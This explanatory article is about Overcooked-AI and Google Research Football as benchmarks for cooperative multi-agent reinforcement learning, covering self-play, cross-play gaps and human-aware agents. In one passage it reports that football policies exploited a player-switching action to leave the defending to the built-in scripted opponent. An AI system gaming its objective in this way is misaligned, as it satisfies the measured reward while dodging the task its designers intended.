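# Overcooked and Google Research Football as tests of cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

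## Team learning and the rules of the two games

Overcooked-AI and Google Research Football, both from 2019, are computer games for studying teamwork between artificial agents. In Overcooked-AI, two cooks share a small kitchen and one score, which rises each time either of them serves an onion soup. In Google Research Football, a learning program controls one or more players on a football team, while a hand-written program controls the other team. Researchers use both games in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), which means training several agents by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. An agent is whatever chooses a player's actions. It is usually a neural network, though in some experiments a person takes one of the places.

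Researchers often name the two games together, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists both as benchmarks for fully cooperative tasks. But they place quite different demands on a team. The original Overcooked kitchens have two workers, no opponent and no hidden information. A football match has 22 players, including an opposing team that defends and attacks, and goals are so rare that a beginner may play for a long time without seeing one.

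### Partners and conventions

Suppose two people are carrying boxes from a van up a narrow staircase, and their employer pays both the same amount for each box, whoever carried it. This is a shared reward, so neither mover gains by outdoing the other. The return is the total reward collected in one episode, which is one complete round of play. For the movers, an episode is a shift and the return is what they have earned by the end of it. Each mover also has a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from what he or she observes or remembers. For example, part of a mover's policy might be to wait on the landing if someone is coming down.

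When the movers pass each other on the stairs, the one going up can keep to the wall or to the banister. Either habit works if the other person takes the other side. MARL researchers call such a habit a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if the partner follows it too. A pair that has worked together for months will have settled on one, probably without discussing it.

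Suppose a second pair of movers has spent the same months on another staircase and settled on the opposite side. A self-play test measures how well each pair works with its original partners together. Self-play is also the name of the training method in which agents practise with one another, often with copies of themselves. A cross-play test swaps one mover between the pairs, so that agents from separate training runs work together. If the original pairs move 60 boxes and the mixed pairs move 35, the cross-play gap is 25 boxes. The mixed pairs lack zero-shot coordination, which is the ability to work well with a new partner from the first episode, without joint practice.

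A mixed pair can fail for reasons other than a clash of conventions. A mover whose old partner always carried every box straight to the flat may never have seen a box left on the landing, and may walk past it. The cause here is limited state coverage, which is how much of the range of possible situations an agent met in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes and adds a third, which is that some training runs end in mediocre play. The gap is a single number, so an experimenter cannot tell from it which cause is at work.

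Working with human partners is slow and expensive, so researchers often train a model to imitate recorded human play and use this human proxy in place of a person. The best response to a given partner or opponent is the policy that earns the most reward with that partner or against that opponent. The best response to a clumsy partner may be quite different from the best response to an expert.

### The formal model and the usual training methods

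The standard mathematical description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In words, it is a team that shares a reward while each member sees only part of the situation and acts on its own. Gessler and colleagues define it by eight items:

- *n*, the number of agents;
- *S*, the set of states, where a state is a full description of the situation (where each cook stands, what each is holding, how long each pot has been on);
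- *A*, the actions open to each agent;
- *T*, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the current state and everyone's actions are known;
- *Ω*, the set of possible observations;
- *O*, the function that determines what each agent observes;
- *R*, the reward function, with one reward for the whole team;
- *γ*, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

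Play proceeds in steps. At step *t* the game is in state sₜ, and every agent chooses an action at the same moment, using only its own observations so far. Together the choices form the joint action aₜ. The next state follows from *T*, the team receives R(sₜ, aₜ), and each agent gets a new observation of its own. The aim is to find the joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ), one policy per agent, with the highest expected return:

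J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

E is the average over the randomness in the game and the policies. Published scores for the two games are total points or goals, without the discount.

In this notation, if two separate training runs, *a* and *b*, each produce a pair of agents, then J(π₁ᵃ, π₂ᵃ) is a self-play return and J(π₁ᵃ, π₂ᵇ) is a cross-play return. Ordinary training maximises only the self-play return, so it does not reward an agent for working well with partners from other runs. When a task has several equally good joint policies, which one a run learns depends on chance.

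A Dec-POMDP is hard in principle because it is both decentralised and partially observable. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that an agent acting optimally would have to keep track of the hidden state and of what its teammates have seen and are likely to do. The exact calculation is usually infeasible, so researchers give the network some memory and hope that it learns an approximation. In the worst case the problem is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Tessera and colleagues point out that this result applies to the whole class of problems, and a particular benchmark can be much easier. In the original Overcooked-AI, for example, both cooks observe the entire kitchen, so the problem is decentralised but not partially observable.

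Many of the experiments on both games train their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely, and limits how much one update can change the policy. Multi-agent versions often add centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how well the game is going from information that no single agent has. The critic isn't used during play, when each agent acts on its own observations. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, found that this arrangement dominates in the games they reviewed.

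### Overcooked-AI

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) wanted a game in which coordination was difficult but ordinary learning algorithms still worked. They thought no existing environment had been designed to make coordination difficult, so they made their own. They based it on the commercial video game *Overcooked* (2016), with only three kinds of object: onions, dishes and soups.

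The Overcooked kitchen is a grid. A cook takes an onion from a dispenser, carries it to a pot and drops it in. Once the pot holds three onions, the soup cooks for 20 steps. Either cook can then fill a dish at the pot and deliver it to the serving area, which earns both players 20 points. The dispensers never run out, so the players can keep making soup. There is no penalty for taking a long time to make a soup or for leaving an onion on a counter.

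Each player has six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, and "interact". Interacting picks up an onion, puts it on a counter or fills a dish, depending on the square the player is facing. The players cannot send messages. The instructions for human participants in *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that learn to coordinate during play, state that the two cooks cannot occupy the same square. If they meet in a passage one square wide, one of them therefore has to back up.

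Carroll and colleagues gave their learning agents the state as a stack of 20 grids the size of the kitchen, each marking one kind of fact, such as the player's own position or the objects on the counters. An untrained agent acting at random would hardly ever complete a delivery, so they added small rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and lifting out a finished soup. They reduced these extra rewards to zero as training went on. Their reported scores come from episodes of 400 steps, the usual length.

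Trained pairs reach 260 points in 400 steps on the Cramped Room layout, which is 13 soups, or about one every 31 steps. The layout's only pot is busy for 20 of those 31 steps. That leaves the pair about 11 steps to empty it and load three more onions, with little time to lose to collisions.

A layout is the map of a kitchen, and it determines what each player can reach. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, each to pose a particular difficulty.

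Cramped Room is a small open space in which both players can reach everything and constantly get in each other's way. They have to coordinate their movement but need hardly any strategy. In Asymmetric Advantages, the players work in separate halves and share the pots. Each half has all the supplies, but at different distances, so one cook is better placed to load onions and the other to deliver. A good pair divides the work that way.

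Coordination Ring is a narrow loop around a central counter. The players have to travel between the bottom left and top right corners, and they meet head-on unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. As in the staircase example, the two conventions are equally good. Forced Coordination puts a counter between the players, with onions and dishes on one side and pots and the serving area on the other. The players cannot collide, and neither can serve a soup without the other. Counter Circuit is a longer loop. The best strategy, which is not obvious, is to pass onions across the central counter because this is quicker than carrying them around.

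The self-play returns that Gessler and colleagues measured for PPO agents roughly indicate the pace in each kitchen. The last two columns convert these returns using 400 steps per episode.

| Layout | Average self-play return | Soups per episode | Steps per soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 13.0 | 31 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 13.9 | 29 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 10.7 | 37 |
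| Forced Coordination | 199 | 10.0 | 40 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 8.2 | 49 |

A return of 200 is thus mediocre in one kitchen and about as much as these agents achieve in another. It also helps to know what one person can do without any help. When Carroll and colleagues cleaned their recordings of human pairs, they discarded games that fell below roughly what a single human could manage, and for Cramped Room they put that level at 220 points over about 1,200 steps. That comes to some 73 points in an episode of normal length. A pair that scores 70 there may contain one cook who does everything and one who merely keeps out of the way. (Their list also has a figure for Forced Coordination, 160 points, which cannot literally be a solo score, since nobody can finish a soup alone in that kitchen.)

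Scores from different versions of the game are not directly comparable, and interpreting one requires knowing the layout, the cooking time and the length of the episode. In a current re-implementation, CoGrid's *Overcooked*, soup takes 30 steps to cook and episodes last 1,000 steps, although a delivery still earns 20 points. The official software package now allows soups of up to three ingredients, according to PyPI's *Overcooked-AI* page, whereas the original version always required three onions. Some recent experiments with people use episodes of 200 steps.

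### Google Research Football

In *Google Research Football*, Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019) set out to address problems with existing test games. Researchers could already solve many popular ones within hours. Others, such as StarCraft II, needed more computing power than most groups had. Several were deterministic, closed-source or limited to a single player. The team turned an open-source football game into a simulator that runs about 140 million steps a day on one six-core machine, the equivalent of some 47,000 full matches.

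A full match has 11 players on each side and lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes at ten steps a second. The simulator applies the normal rules, including offside, corners, penalties, and yellow and red cards. Players differ in speed and accuracy and get tired, but both teams field the same set of players.

Each player under the learner's control has 19 actions. Eight are directions of movement and four are ways of kicking the ball: a short pass, a long pass, a high pass and a shot. The remaining seven are sprinting, dribbling, a sliding tackle, doing nothing, and three commands that stop a movement, a sprint or a dribble. The stop commands are needed because a player who starts to run keeps running until given one. Kurach and colleagues also tried an action for switching between players in defence, but removed it when they noticed that policies used it to let the scripted program do the defending.

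That scripted program, the built-in AI, plays the whole opposing team. Researchers set its difficulty between 0 and 1, which changes how quickly it reacts and makes decisions. The suggested levels are 0.05 for easy, 0.6 for medium and 0.95 for hard. By default, the built-in AI also uses simple scripted rules to move every teammate the learner is not controlling at that moment. The learner controls one active player at a time. When its team has the ball, the active player is the one who has it, so after a completed pass the same policy takes over the receiver. Researchers who want several learners on the pitch have to request them, and the number they request matters a good deal.

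The simulator offers the situation in three formats:

- pixels, a colour image of 1,280 by 720 points, the same picture a human player would see;
- the Super Mini Map, four grids of 72 by 96 cells, which mark the learner's team, the opposing team, the ball and the player now under control;
- floats, a list of 115 numbers with the players' coordinates, the position and direction of the ball, who has it, and so on.

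One frame of pixels or of the mini map does not show which way the ball is moving, so researchers often stack several frames. Unlike Overcooked, Google Research Football also involves chance by default. Google Research explained when it announced the simulator that the default stochastic mode has randomness in both the environment and the opponent's actions, so the same shot from the edge of the box can end in different ways. In deterministic mode, a fixed policy against a fixed opponent produces the same match every time, so repeated wins against the bot provide no more evidence of a team's ability than the first.

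Google Research Football has two built-in rewards. The scoring reward is +1 for a goal and −1 for a goal conceded. It tracks the score directly but is hard to learn from, since a beginner may need a long run of lucky actions to get past a defence and a goalkeeper even once. The checkpoint reward adds smaller rewards for moving the ball towards the goal. Kurach and colleagues divided the opponent's half into ten zones by distance from the goal, and the team receives an extra 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each zone during an episode. When the team scores, it also receives any checkpoint rewards it had not yet collected, so shooting from a distance does not reduce its total.

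A team that advances through six zones and then loses the ball earns 0.6 without scoring. A team that reaches four zones, shoots from there and scores earns 0.4 on the way, 1 for the goal and the remaining 0.6, for a total of 2. The zone reward depends only on possession, so one player who dribbles through all ten zones earns as much as a team that passes its way through. Neither this reward nor the one for goals is specifically for cooperation. The same is true in Overcooked, where a soup is worth 20 points whether one cook made it or two.

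Kurach and colleagues call full matches against the built-in AI the Football Benchmarks, which have easy, medium and hard levels. The usual score is the average goal difference, so a result of 2 means the team wins by two goals on average. Learning to win at the harder levels takes hundreds of millions of steps. For quicker experiments, researchers can use the Football Academy, a set of 11 drills called academy scenarios.

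The four simplest drills hardly require teamwork. In the first two, one player has the ball in front of an empty goal, either close up or from the middle of the pitch. The third adds five opponents who give chase, and the fourth also adds a goalkeeper. The next two drills have two attackers at the edge of the box against a defender and a goalkeeper. In "pass and shoot with keeper", the defender stands beside the attacker who has the ball, so the natural solution is to pass to the unmarked teammate. In "run, pass and shoot with keeper", the defender stands beside the teammate, leaving the attacker with the ball free. In the best known drill, "3 versus 1 with keeper", the central attacker starts with the ball, facing a lone defender, with a free teammate on either side. After that come a corner, two counter-attacks (four attackers against one or two defenders, with everyone else running back),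 and a full match against opponents who cannot move and can only intercept a ball that comes close.

Most drills run at medium difficulty and end after 400 steps, or earlier if a team scores, the attackers lose the ball or play stops. A team can therefore score at most once per attempt, and an average scoring reward of 0.8 means roughly four goals in five attempts. These short episodes also leave out much of what makes football difficult, since a team learns to finish an attack but gets no practice in winning the ball back or protecting a lead.

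### Who uses the two games, and for what

Neither Overcooked nor Google Research Football is the most common testbed in cooperative MARL. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers from 2016 to 2022. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, appeared in 37 of them, and the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, in which discs move about a plane, appeared in 33. This count is bound to favour older environments because it starts three years before Overcooked-AI and Google Research Football existed. But Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found that the same two environments were the most used and that newer ones were generally still little used.

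Outside MARL, *Overcooked* is used less often than its reputation suggests. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) analysed 54 experiments on teams of people and AI, and only two used *Overcooked*. The true share is probably higher, because the review searched for papers with "human-AI teaming" in the title or keywords, and much of the work on the game is described as "coordination" instead.

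Each game is a standard test for a different kind of question. Gessler and colleagues describe Overcooked as one of the most popular benchmarks for coordination, and researchers keep using it to support claims about human partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 participants each played six episodes, one with each of six kinds of agent, and afterwards rated whether the agent had adapted to them or got in their way. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025) lists football among the widely used MARL environments, and researchers typically use it to support claims about a training method. *GRASP* (2026), for instance, tests its learning algorithm on StarCraft battles and football to see how well agents perform after training together. Much of this football research uses small drills, and according to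 the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), most earlier work involved only a few agents, as in 3 versus 1.

The tools that come with each game reinforce the same division. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared sixteen multi-agent benchmarks and games feature by feature. Overcooked-AI was one of only two with full tools for zero-shot coordination tests, and it has no scripted opponents because the game has no opponents. Google Research Football has strong scripted opponents but only partial support for zero-shot tests. Researchers divide the games this way more from habit than necessity, since *ZSC-Eval*, a 2023 toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, includes the football drill with three attackers alongside its Overcooked kitchens.

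A deeper reason to test agents separately with partners and opponents is that an opponent's unexpected mistakes tend to help an agent, while a partner's hurt them both. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects a payoff of 3 but gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, an agent that plans for a perfect partner aims for a payoff of 8 but gets 1 when the partner takes the wrong turn. Doing well against opponents is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well with an unfamiliar partner.

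Even within one game, a score can have several explanations, so it may reveal little about how well a team cooperates. A pair that earns 260 points in Cramped Room may have learned to respond to whatever the other cook does, or it may have learned one routine that fails if someone misplaces a plate. Three attackers who score in four attempts out of five may be drawing the defender away for one another, or one of them may be scoring without the others' help. Tessera and colleagues warn that high returns can conceal a failure to learn the coordination a task was meant to require. Low returns are also ambiguous, since they may result from an unfamiliar situation, a clash of conventions or a lack of skill.

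## Playing with a partner never met in training

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, even without any human games to learn from. Human opponents play in ways that these programs did not encounter in training, yet this has done the programs little harm. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this was because the games are competitive, and that agents trained the same way would do much worse with an unfamiliar human as a partner.

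### Strangers as opponents and as partners

In Carroll and colleagues' two small games, one competitive and one cooperative, the agent goes left or right, then the human does. A human mistake raised the agent's payoff from an expected 3 to 7 in the competitive game and cut it from an expected 8 to 1 in the cooperative one. The competitive game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so the human wants to keep the agent's payoff low. The agent therefore works backwards from the human's best replies. The best reply leaves the agent with 3 if it went right and less if it went left, so it goes right. Assuming a perfect opponent is harmless here, because any other reply after the agent goes right can only raise its payoff.

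In the cooperative game, both players want a high payoff. The agent goes left because it assumes that its partner will then head for the 8 on that branch. If the partner takes the other turn by mistake, they get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree. An agent that allowed for this mistake could have gone right.

Both examples illustrate a general rule. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Suppose self-play has reached an equilibrium (π₁, π₂), and let u(π₁, π₂) be the learner's average payoff. Then suppose a new partner with policy σ replaces the second player.

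- In a zero-sum game, the second player's payoff is −u. By the definition of equilibrium, switching to σ cannot raise −u, so it cannot lower u. Hence u(π₁, σ) ≥ u(π₁, π₂).
- In a shared-reward game, the second player's payoff is u itself. Switching to σ cannot raise it. Hence u(π₁, σ) ≤ u(π₁, π₂).

The self-play score is thus the least the learner can expect against any opponent, but the most it can expect with any partner.

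MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, measure how far an agent's score can fall when it plays with a newcomer. They define vulnerability as the agent's payoff in training minus its payoff with the worst possible newcomer. Vulnerability is zero at an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. They contrast this with a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b* and receive 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. If separate training runs settle on different letters, a pair with one player from each run receives 0, so the vulnerability is 1, the maximum possible in this game.

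Even in zero-sum games, self-play is safe only if it reaches an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose at random, but a single network playing against itself tends to circle around that point without settling on it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that in such games the average of the policies over training converges, while the latest policy does not. A good opponent may therefore be able to exploit the final policy if a researcher keeps only that one.

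Extra training cannot guarantee that an agent will play well with a partner it has never met. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that even infinite computing power would not be enough, because there may be endless ways to cooperate and people use only a few of them. For example, agents that invented a language with copies of themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English. Bakhtin and colleagues also describe DORA, an earlier program that learned the board game Diplomacy without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full seven-player game, where players both compete and cooperate, it played poorly with anyone other than copies of itself.

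Self-play can still prepare agents to play with people. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained language models by self-play in a negotiation game with cooperative and competitive versions. After this training, the models scored 2.5 to 6 times as much with human partners as they had before. They had already learned from human writing, which probably gave them many human conventions to start with, whereas an Overcooked agent trained from scratch has none.

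### The experiment in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested their idea on all five Overcooked layouts. They first recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded them playing in pairs. After discarding short and very poor games, they had 12 games for Forced Coordination and 15 to 17 for each of the other layouts. Each game lasted about 1,200 steps.

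They randomly divided the games for each layout into two groups and trained a human proxy on each by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict what the recorded person did next in each situation. The training proxy served as a practice partner for agents, and the test proxy stood in for the unfamiliar human. Without this split, an agent could have been tested with the same partner it had practised with.

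The proxies were crude and sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. Most proxies paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person in the first three layouts, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The test proxy played with six kinds of agent:

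- a self-play agent, trained with PPO alongside itself;
- a population-trained agent, from a group of three that practised with one another while the worst performer was repeatedly replaced by an altered copy of the best;
- a joint planner, which calculated a near-optimal plan for both cooks, carried out its own first action, saw what its partner did and planned again;
- a human-aware agent, trained with PPO alongside the training proxy;
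- a human-aware planner, which chose its actions by predicting what the training proxy would do;
- the training proxy itself, as a test of plain imitation.

When the human-aware agent trained with a competent proxy from the start, it often let the proxy do all the cooking and never learned to play well. In every layout except Forced Coordination, Carroll and colleagues therefore started it in self-play and gradually replaced its partner with the proxy. Forced Coordination didn't need this because an agent that stays idle there earns no reward.

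The learning agents' scores are averages over 100 episodes of 400 steps, and training was repeated with five random seeds. A "gold standard" agent was also trained directly with the test proxy, to show how well a PPO agent could score if it knew its partner in advance. A slow partner lowers the score however well the agent plays, so the drop from the self-play score to the gold standard is roughly the effect of having a weaker partner. Any further drop comes from the agent's failure to suit that partner.

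Carroll and colleagues published the scores for each layout as bar charts without exact figures, but the differences are clear. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the test proxy, they struggled even to match plain imitation and scored well below the gold standard. The human-aware agent did better than both and came closer to the gold standard, even though it was tested with a different partner model from the one it trained with.

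The planners needed so much computation that Carroll and colleagues could run them in only two layouts, for 100 steps at a time. They multiplied the resulting scores by four. The joint planner scored higher when paired with itself than the self-play agent did, but it fell far below the gold standard when paired with the test proxy. Much of the drop seemed to come from its assumption that its partner would move as efficiently as possible. A planner with an exact model of the test proxy did well. But the human-aware planner, which had only the training proxy as a model, often got stuck in a loop with its partner for the rest of the episode, even though a rough model of human play had helped the learning agent.

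### Sixty human partners

Carroll and colleagues next tested the agents with 60 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each person played with one kind of agent: self-play, population-trained or human-aware. Everyone played all five layouts in the same order.

The human-aware agent scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. In some cases, it did better with a person than two people did together. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the scatter within them, gave F(2, 224) = 6.49, and a value that high would occur less than 1% of the time if the agents were equally good. The human-aware agent scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

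This evidence is weaker than it may look. The 224 is the number of games, and there were only about 20 people per agent. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues noted that the error bars were clearly separated in only two layouts. Another reviewer noted that the layouts came in a fixed order and worried that people might improve from one to the next. That would complicate comparisons between layouts, though it should affect all three agents alike.

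The result also depends on which games count. Many participants hardly tried to cook and instead watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. Carroll and colleagues excluded these games and those with broken recordings, 41 in all. When they put the uncooperative games back, the lead over the population-trained agent was still significant, but the lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = .06). Excluding these games is reasonable for measuring how well an agent works with someone who wants soup, but it also removes a kind of partner the agent never met in training.

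*Interaction Flexibility in Artificial Agents Teaming with Humans* (Nalepka, Gregory-Dunsmore and colleagues, 2021) retested two of the original agents in a modified Coordination Ring. This time, each of the 42 people in the analysis played with both. In two minutes they served an average of 10.29 soups with the human-aware agent and 7.57 with the self-play agent. Human and agent were both standing still 20% of the time with the human-aware agent and 28% with the self-play agent. This is stronger evidence than the original study provides, though only for one kitchen.

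### Why people narrowed the gap

The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues' main explanation is that people adapt to the agent, while the imitation model that took their place in simulation does not. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play and population-trained agents always carried a finished soup to the serving area by moving right and then down. They kept trying to do this even when someone was standing in the top right corner and going down first would have avoided the collision. People soon learned to stay out of that corner, but the imitation model could not learn during a game and kept blocking the way.

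This kind of adaptation mostly helps the agents with rigid habits, because they leave more for a person to work around. The human-aware agent gains less from it, and never learned to take advantage of a partner who adapts, because its practice partner did not adapt.

Some of the difference between the simulation scores and the user study scores may be unrelated to human adaptation. After the user study, Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings and updated the simulation results, but did not repeat the study with people. The two sets of scores therefore come from slightly different agents.

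The quality of the proxies may also explain why the advantage varied between kitchens. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the human-aware agent had trained with a proxy that modelled people poorly. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to the proxy. In the other position, a self-play agent scored more with the test proxy than with another self-play agent. Self-play had evidently not found the best way to play the partner's role, because at a true equilibrium no partner could have raised the agent's score above its self-play score.

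A model that imitates average human play well still misses some of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that models trained on recordings of human play did not cover the full range of behaviour in them.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) say in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* that most later methods still use practice partners that do not adapt. They instead trained simulated humans to adapt to a set of fixed robot policies, then trained a robot with those adaptive partners. The simulated humans learned to wait until the robot's plan was clear, and the robot learned to commit to a plan first because they would follow. In a version of Overcooked that requires both players, the robot succeeded in 90% of short trials with adaptive partners it had not trained with, compared with 57.5% for the next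 best method. Biswas and colleagues have not yet tested the robot with people.

### Failures in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues also watched the agents play and offered a speculative account of what went wrong. Asymmetric Advantages has two pots, but the self-play agents had learned to use only the top one. People use both, so a person would start filling the bottom pot while the agent waited for them to deliver the soup from the top one. The human-aware agent used whichever pot suited the situation.

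In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually relied on players moving in one direction during each part of the task. People had no such preference, so agent and person kept colliding until the person gave way. The human-aware agent was more flexible. It took the shorter path when carrying a plate to a finished soup, even if someone was in the way, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

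Gessler and colleagues found that the agents Carroll and colleagues had released, including the human-aware ones, could stall even in Cramped Room. If a person left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down, even though it had all the skills needed to make another soup.

### Human behaviour or a wider range of situations

These failures seem to have different causes. The collisions in Coordination Ring seem to come from partners following conflicting conventions. The agent waiting at the top pot may also have been following a convention, or it may never have seen a game in which the bottom pot was in use. The trouble with the plates seems to come from a lack of practice in unusual kitchens.

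Carroll and colleagues raised this problem themselves. The training proxy behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that practises with it meets a wider variety of situations. Perhaps the agent benefited from this variety and not from the proxy's resemblance to a person. If so, researchers could get the same benefit without collecting any human games.

They thought this unlikely and offered two replies. The first was that population training is supposed to produce more robust agents than self-play, yet the population-trained agents had the same trouble with human partners. This reply is rather weak because each population had only three agents. They shared a network design and trained only with one another, so they may not have seen much more variety than a self-play agent.

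The second reply concerns the joint planner, which calculates a new plan from whatever situation it is in. It did badly with the test proxy even though no arrangement of plates and onions could be unfamiliar to it, which shows that wrong expectations about a partner are enough to make a team score badly. The self-play agents had learned from a limited set of situations, so either unfamiliar situations or wrong expectations could explain their low scores.

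Carroll and colleagues accepted that reinforcement learning over a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They proposed training a single agent to work in any layout, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* later trained agents across many generated kitchens. Gessler and colleagues more directly tested the rival explanation, that agents had trained in too narrow a range of situations. They varied the situations in which episodes began but still trained every agent only with itself.

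## Unfamiliar states and incompatible conventions

Two agents from separate training runs may score badly together because they are poorly trained, have seen too few states or follow incompatible conventions. Better training helps a poor player, and more varied practice helps an agent that freezes in unfamiliar situations, but neither is sure to help two cooks who have learned to go round a counter in opposite directions. Gessler and colleagues argue that poor state coverage explains most of the cross-play gap in Overcooked, and that the game is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination.

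### Two guessing games

Gessler and colleagues devised the Button Game to show that agents can fail with strangers even when they have no convention to agree on. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of *N* buttons, numbered from 0. Button *a* lights bulb 2*a* for a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and makes his guess. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

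An even-numbered bulb always means a cat, whichever button Alice pressed, so Bob can guess correctly without knowing her habits. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play. The agents did well with their original partners but failed with partners from other pairs. An Alice who always presses button 3 lights only bulbs 6 and 7, so her Bob learns only what those two mean. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw every bulb in training and guessed perfectly with all ten other Alices.

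The Cat-Dog game, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, resembles the Button Game but poses a real coordination problem. Alice can send Bob a free signal that has no meaning of its own, or she can give up points to send a grounded signal, which gives Bob information he can rely on whatever Alice intended. Suppose that guesses are worth the same as in the Button Game and that sending the grounded signal takes 5 points off the pair's score. Two agents that train together will settle on a code for the free signal and earn 10 points every time. If half of all Alices use the opposite code, a Bob paired with an Alice he didn't train with guesses right half the time, and the pair averages 0. With the grounded signal, a pair earns 5 points whether or not they trained together.

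More experience with the free signals would not help this Bob, because the same signal means "cat" from one Alice and "dog" from another. Self-play also discourages the policy that works with strangers, since it earns only half the reward of a private code.

### Starting from other agents' games

To find out which of these games Overcooked resembles, Gessler and colleagues trained ten PPO agents in each of the five original kitchens by ordinary self-play. They trained another ten with a method they call state augmentation, which has ten rounds. Each round goes as follows:

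1. The researchers pair the agents in every combination and record several games by each pair.
2. They save every tenth state from these games in a shared store. A saved state includes where the cooks are, what they are holding, and what is in the pots and on the counters.
3. Each agent trains in self-play, but every episode starts from a state drawn at random from the store.
4. The researchers empty the store, and the next round begins with the improved agents.

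An agent might therefore start an episode with plates scattered over the counters, or facing a cook who has come round the kitchen in an unfamiliar direction. Both cooks then follow the agent's own policy, so the agent practises in situations that other pairs have reached but never trains with another agent. This should close the gap if poor state coverage is the cause, but not if the agents' conventions clash.

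Both groups trained for the same number of steps, and every pairing then played 500 episodes. The table gives the average scores, with cross-play also shown as a share of self-play.

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Share | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 99% | 259 | 255 | 98% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 100% | 277 | 276 | 100% |
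| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 45% | 269 | 198 | 74% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 69% | 200 | 193 | 97% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 36% | 184 | 140 | 76% |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In the others, the gap fell from 118 points to 71 in Coordination Ring, from 61 to 8 in Forced Coordination and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. Scores for pairs of ordinary agents varied widely around their averages. Some pairs of strangers did as well as partners who had trained together, while others failed to serve even one soup per episode. After state augmentation, no pair failed completely.

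In Forced Coordination the gap closed almost completely, probably because the conventions there are like Alice's choice of button. One cook puts onions on the counter between the two halves of the kitchen, and the other picks them up. A cook who has only found onions on one square may ignore an onion on the next. But the onion is in plain view, so a cook who has practised with onions on every square can use it without prior agreement.

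### Objections to the experiment

With augmented training, agents paired with strangers still score 71 points less than in self-play in Coordination Ring and 44 less in Counter Circuit, a drop of about a quarter in each. Gessler and colleagues reply that these pairs now perform well and never fail outright, and that Counter Circuit is larger than the other kitchens, so agents have more situations to learn. A comparison with ordinary training strengthens their case. In Coordination Ring, strangers with augmented training score 198, not far below the 214 that ordinary agents score with their original partners. In Counter Circuit, the corresponding scores are 140 and 163.

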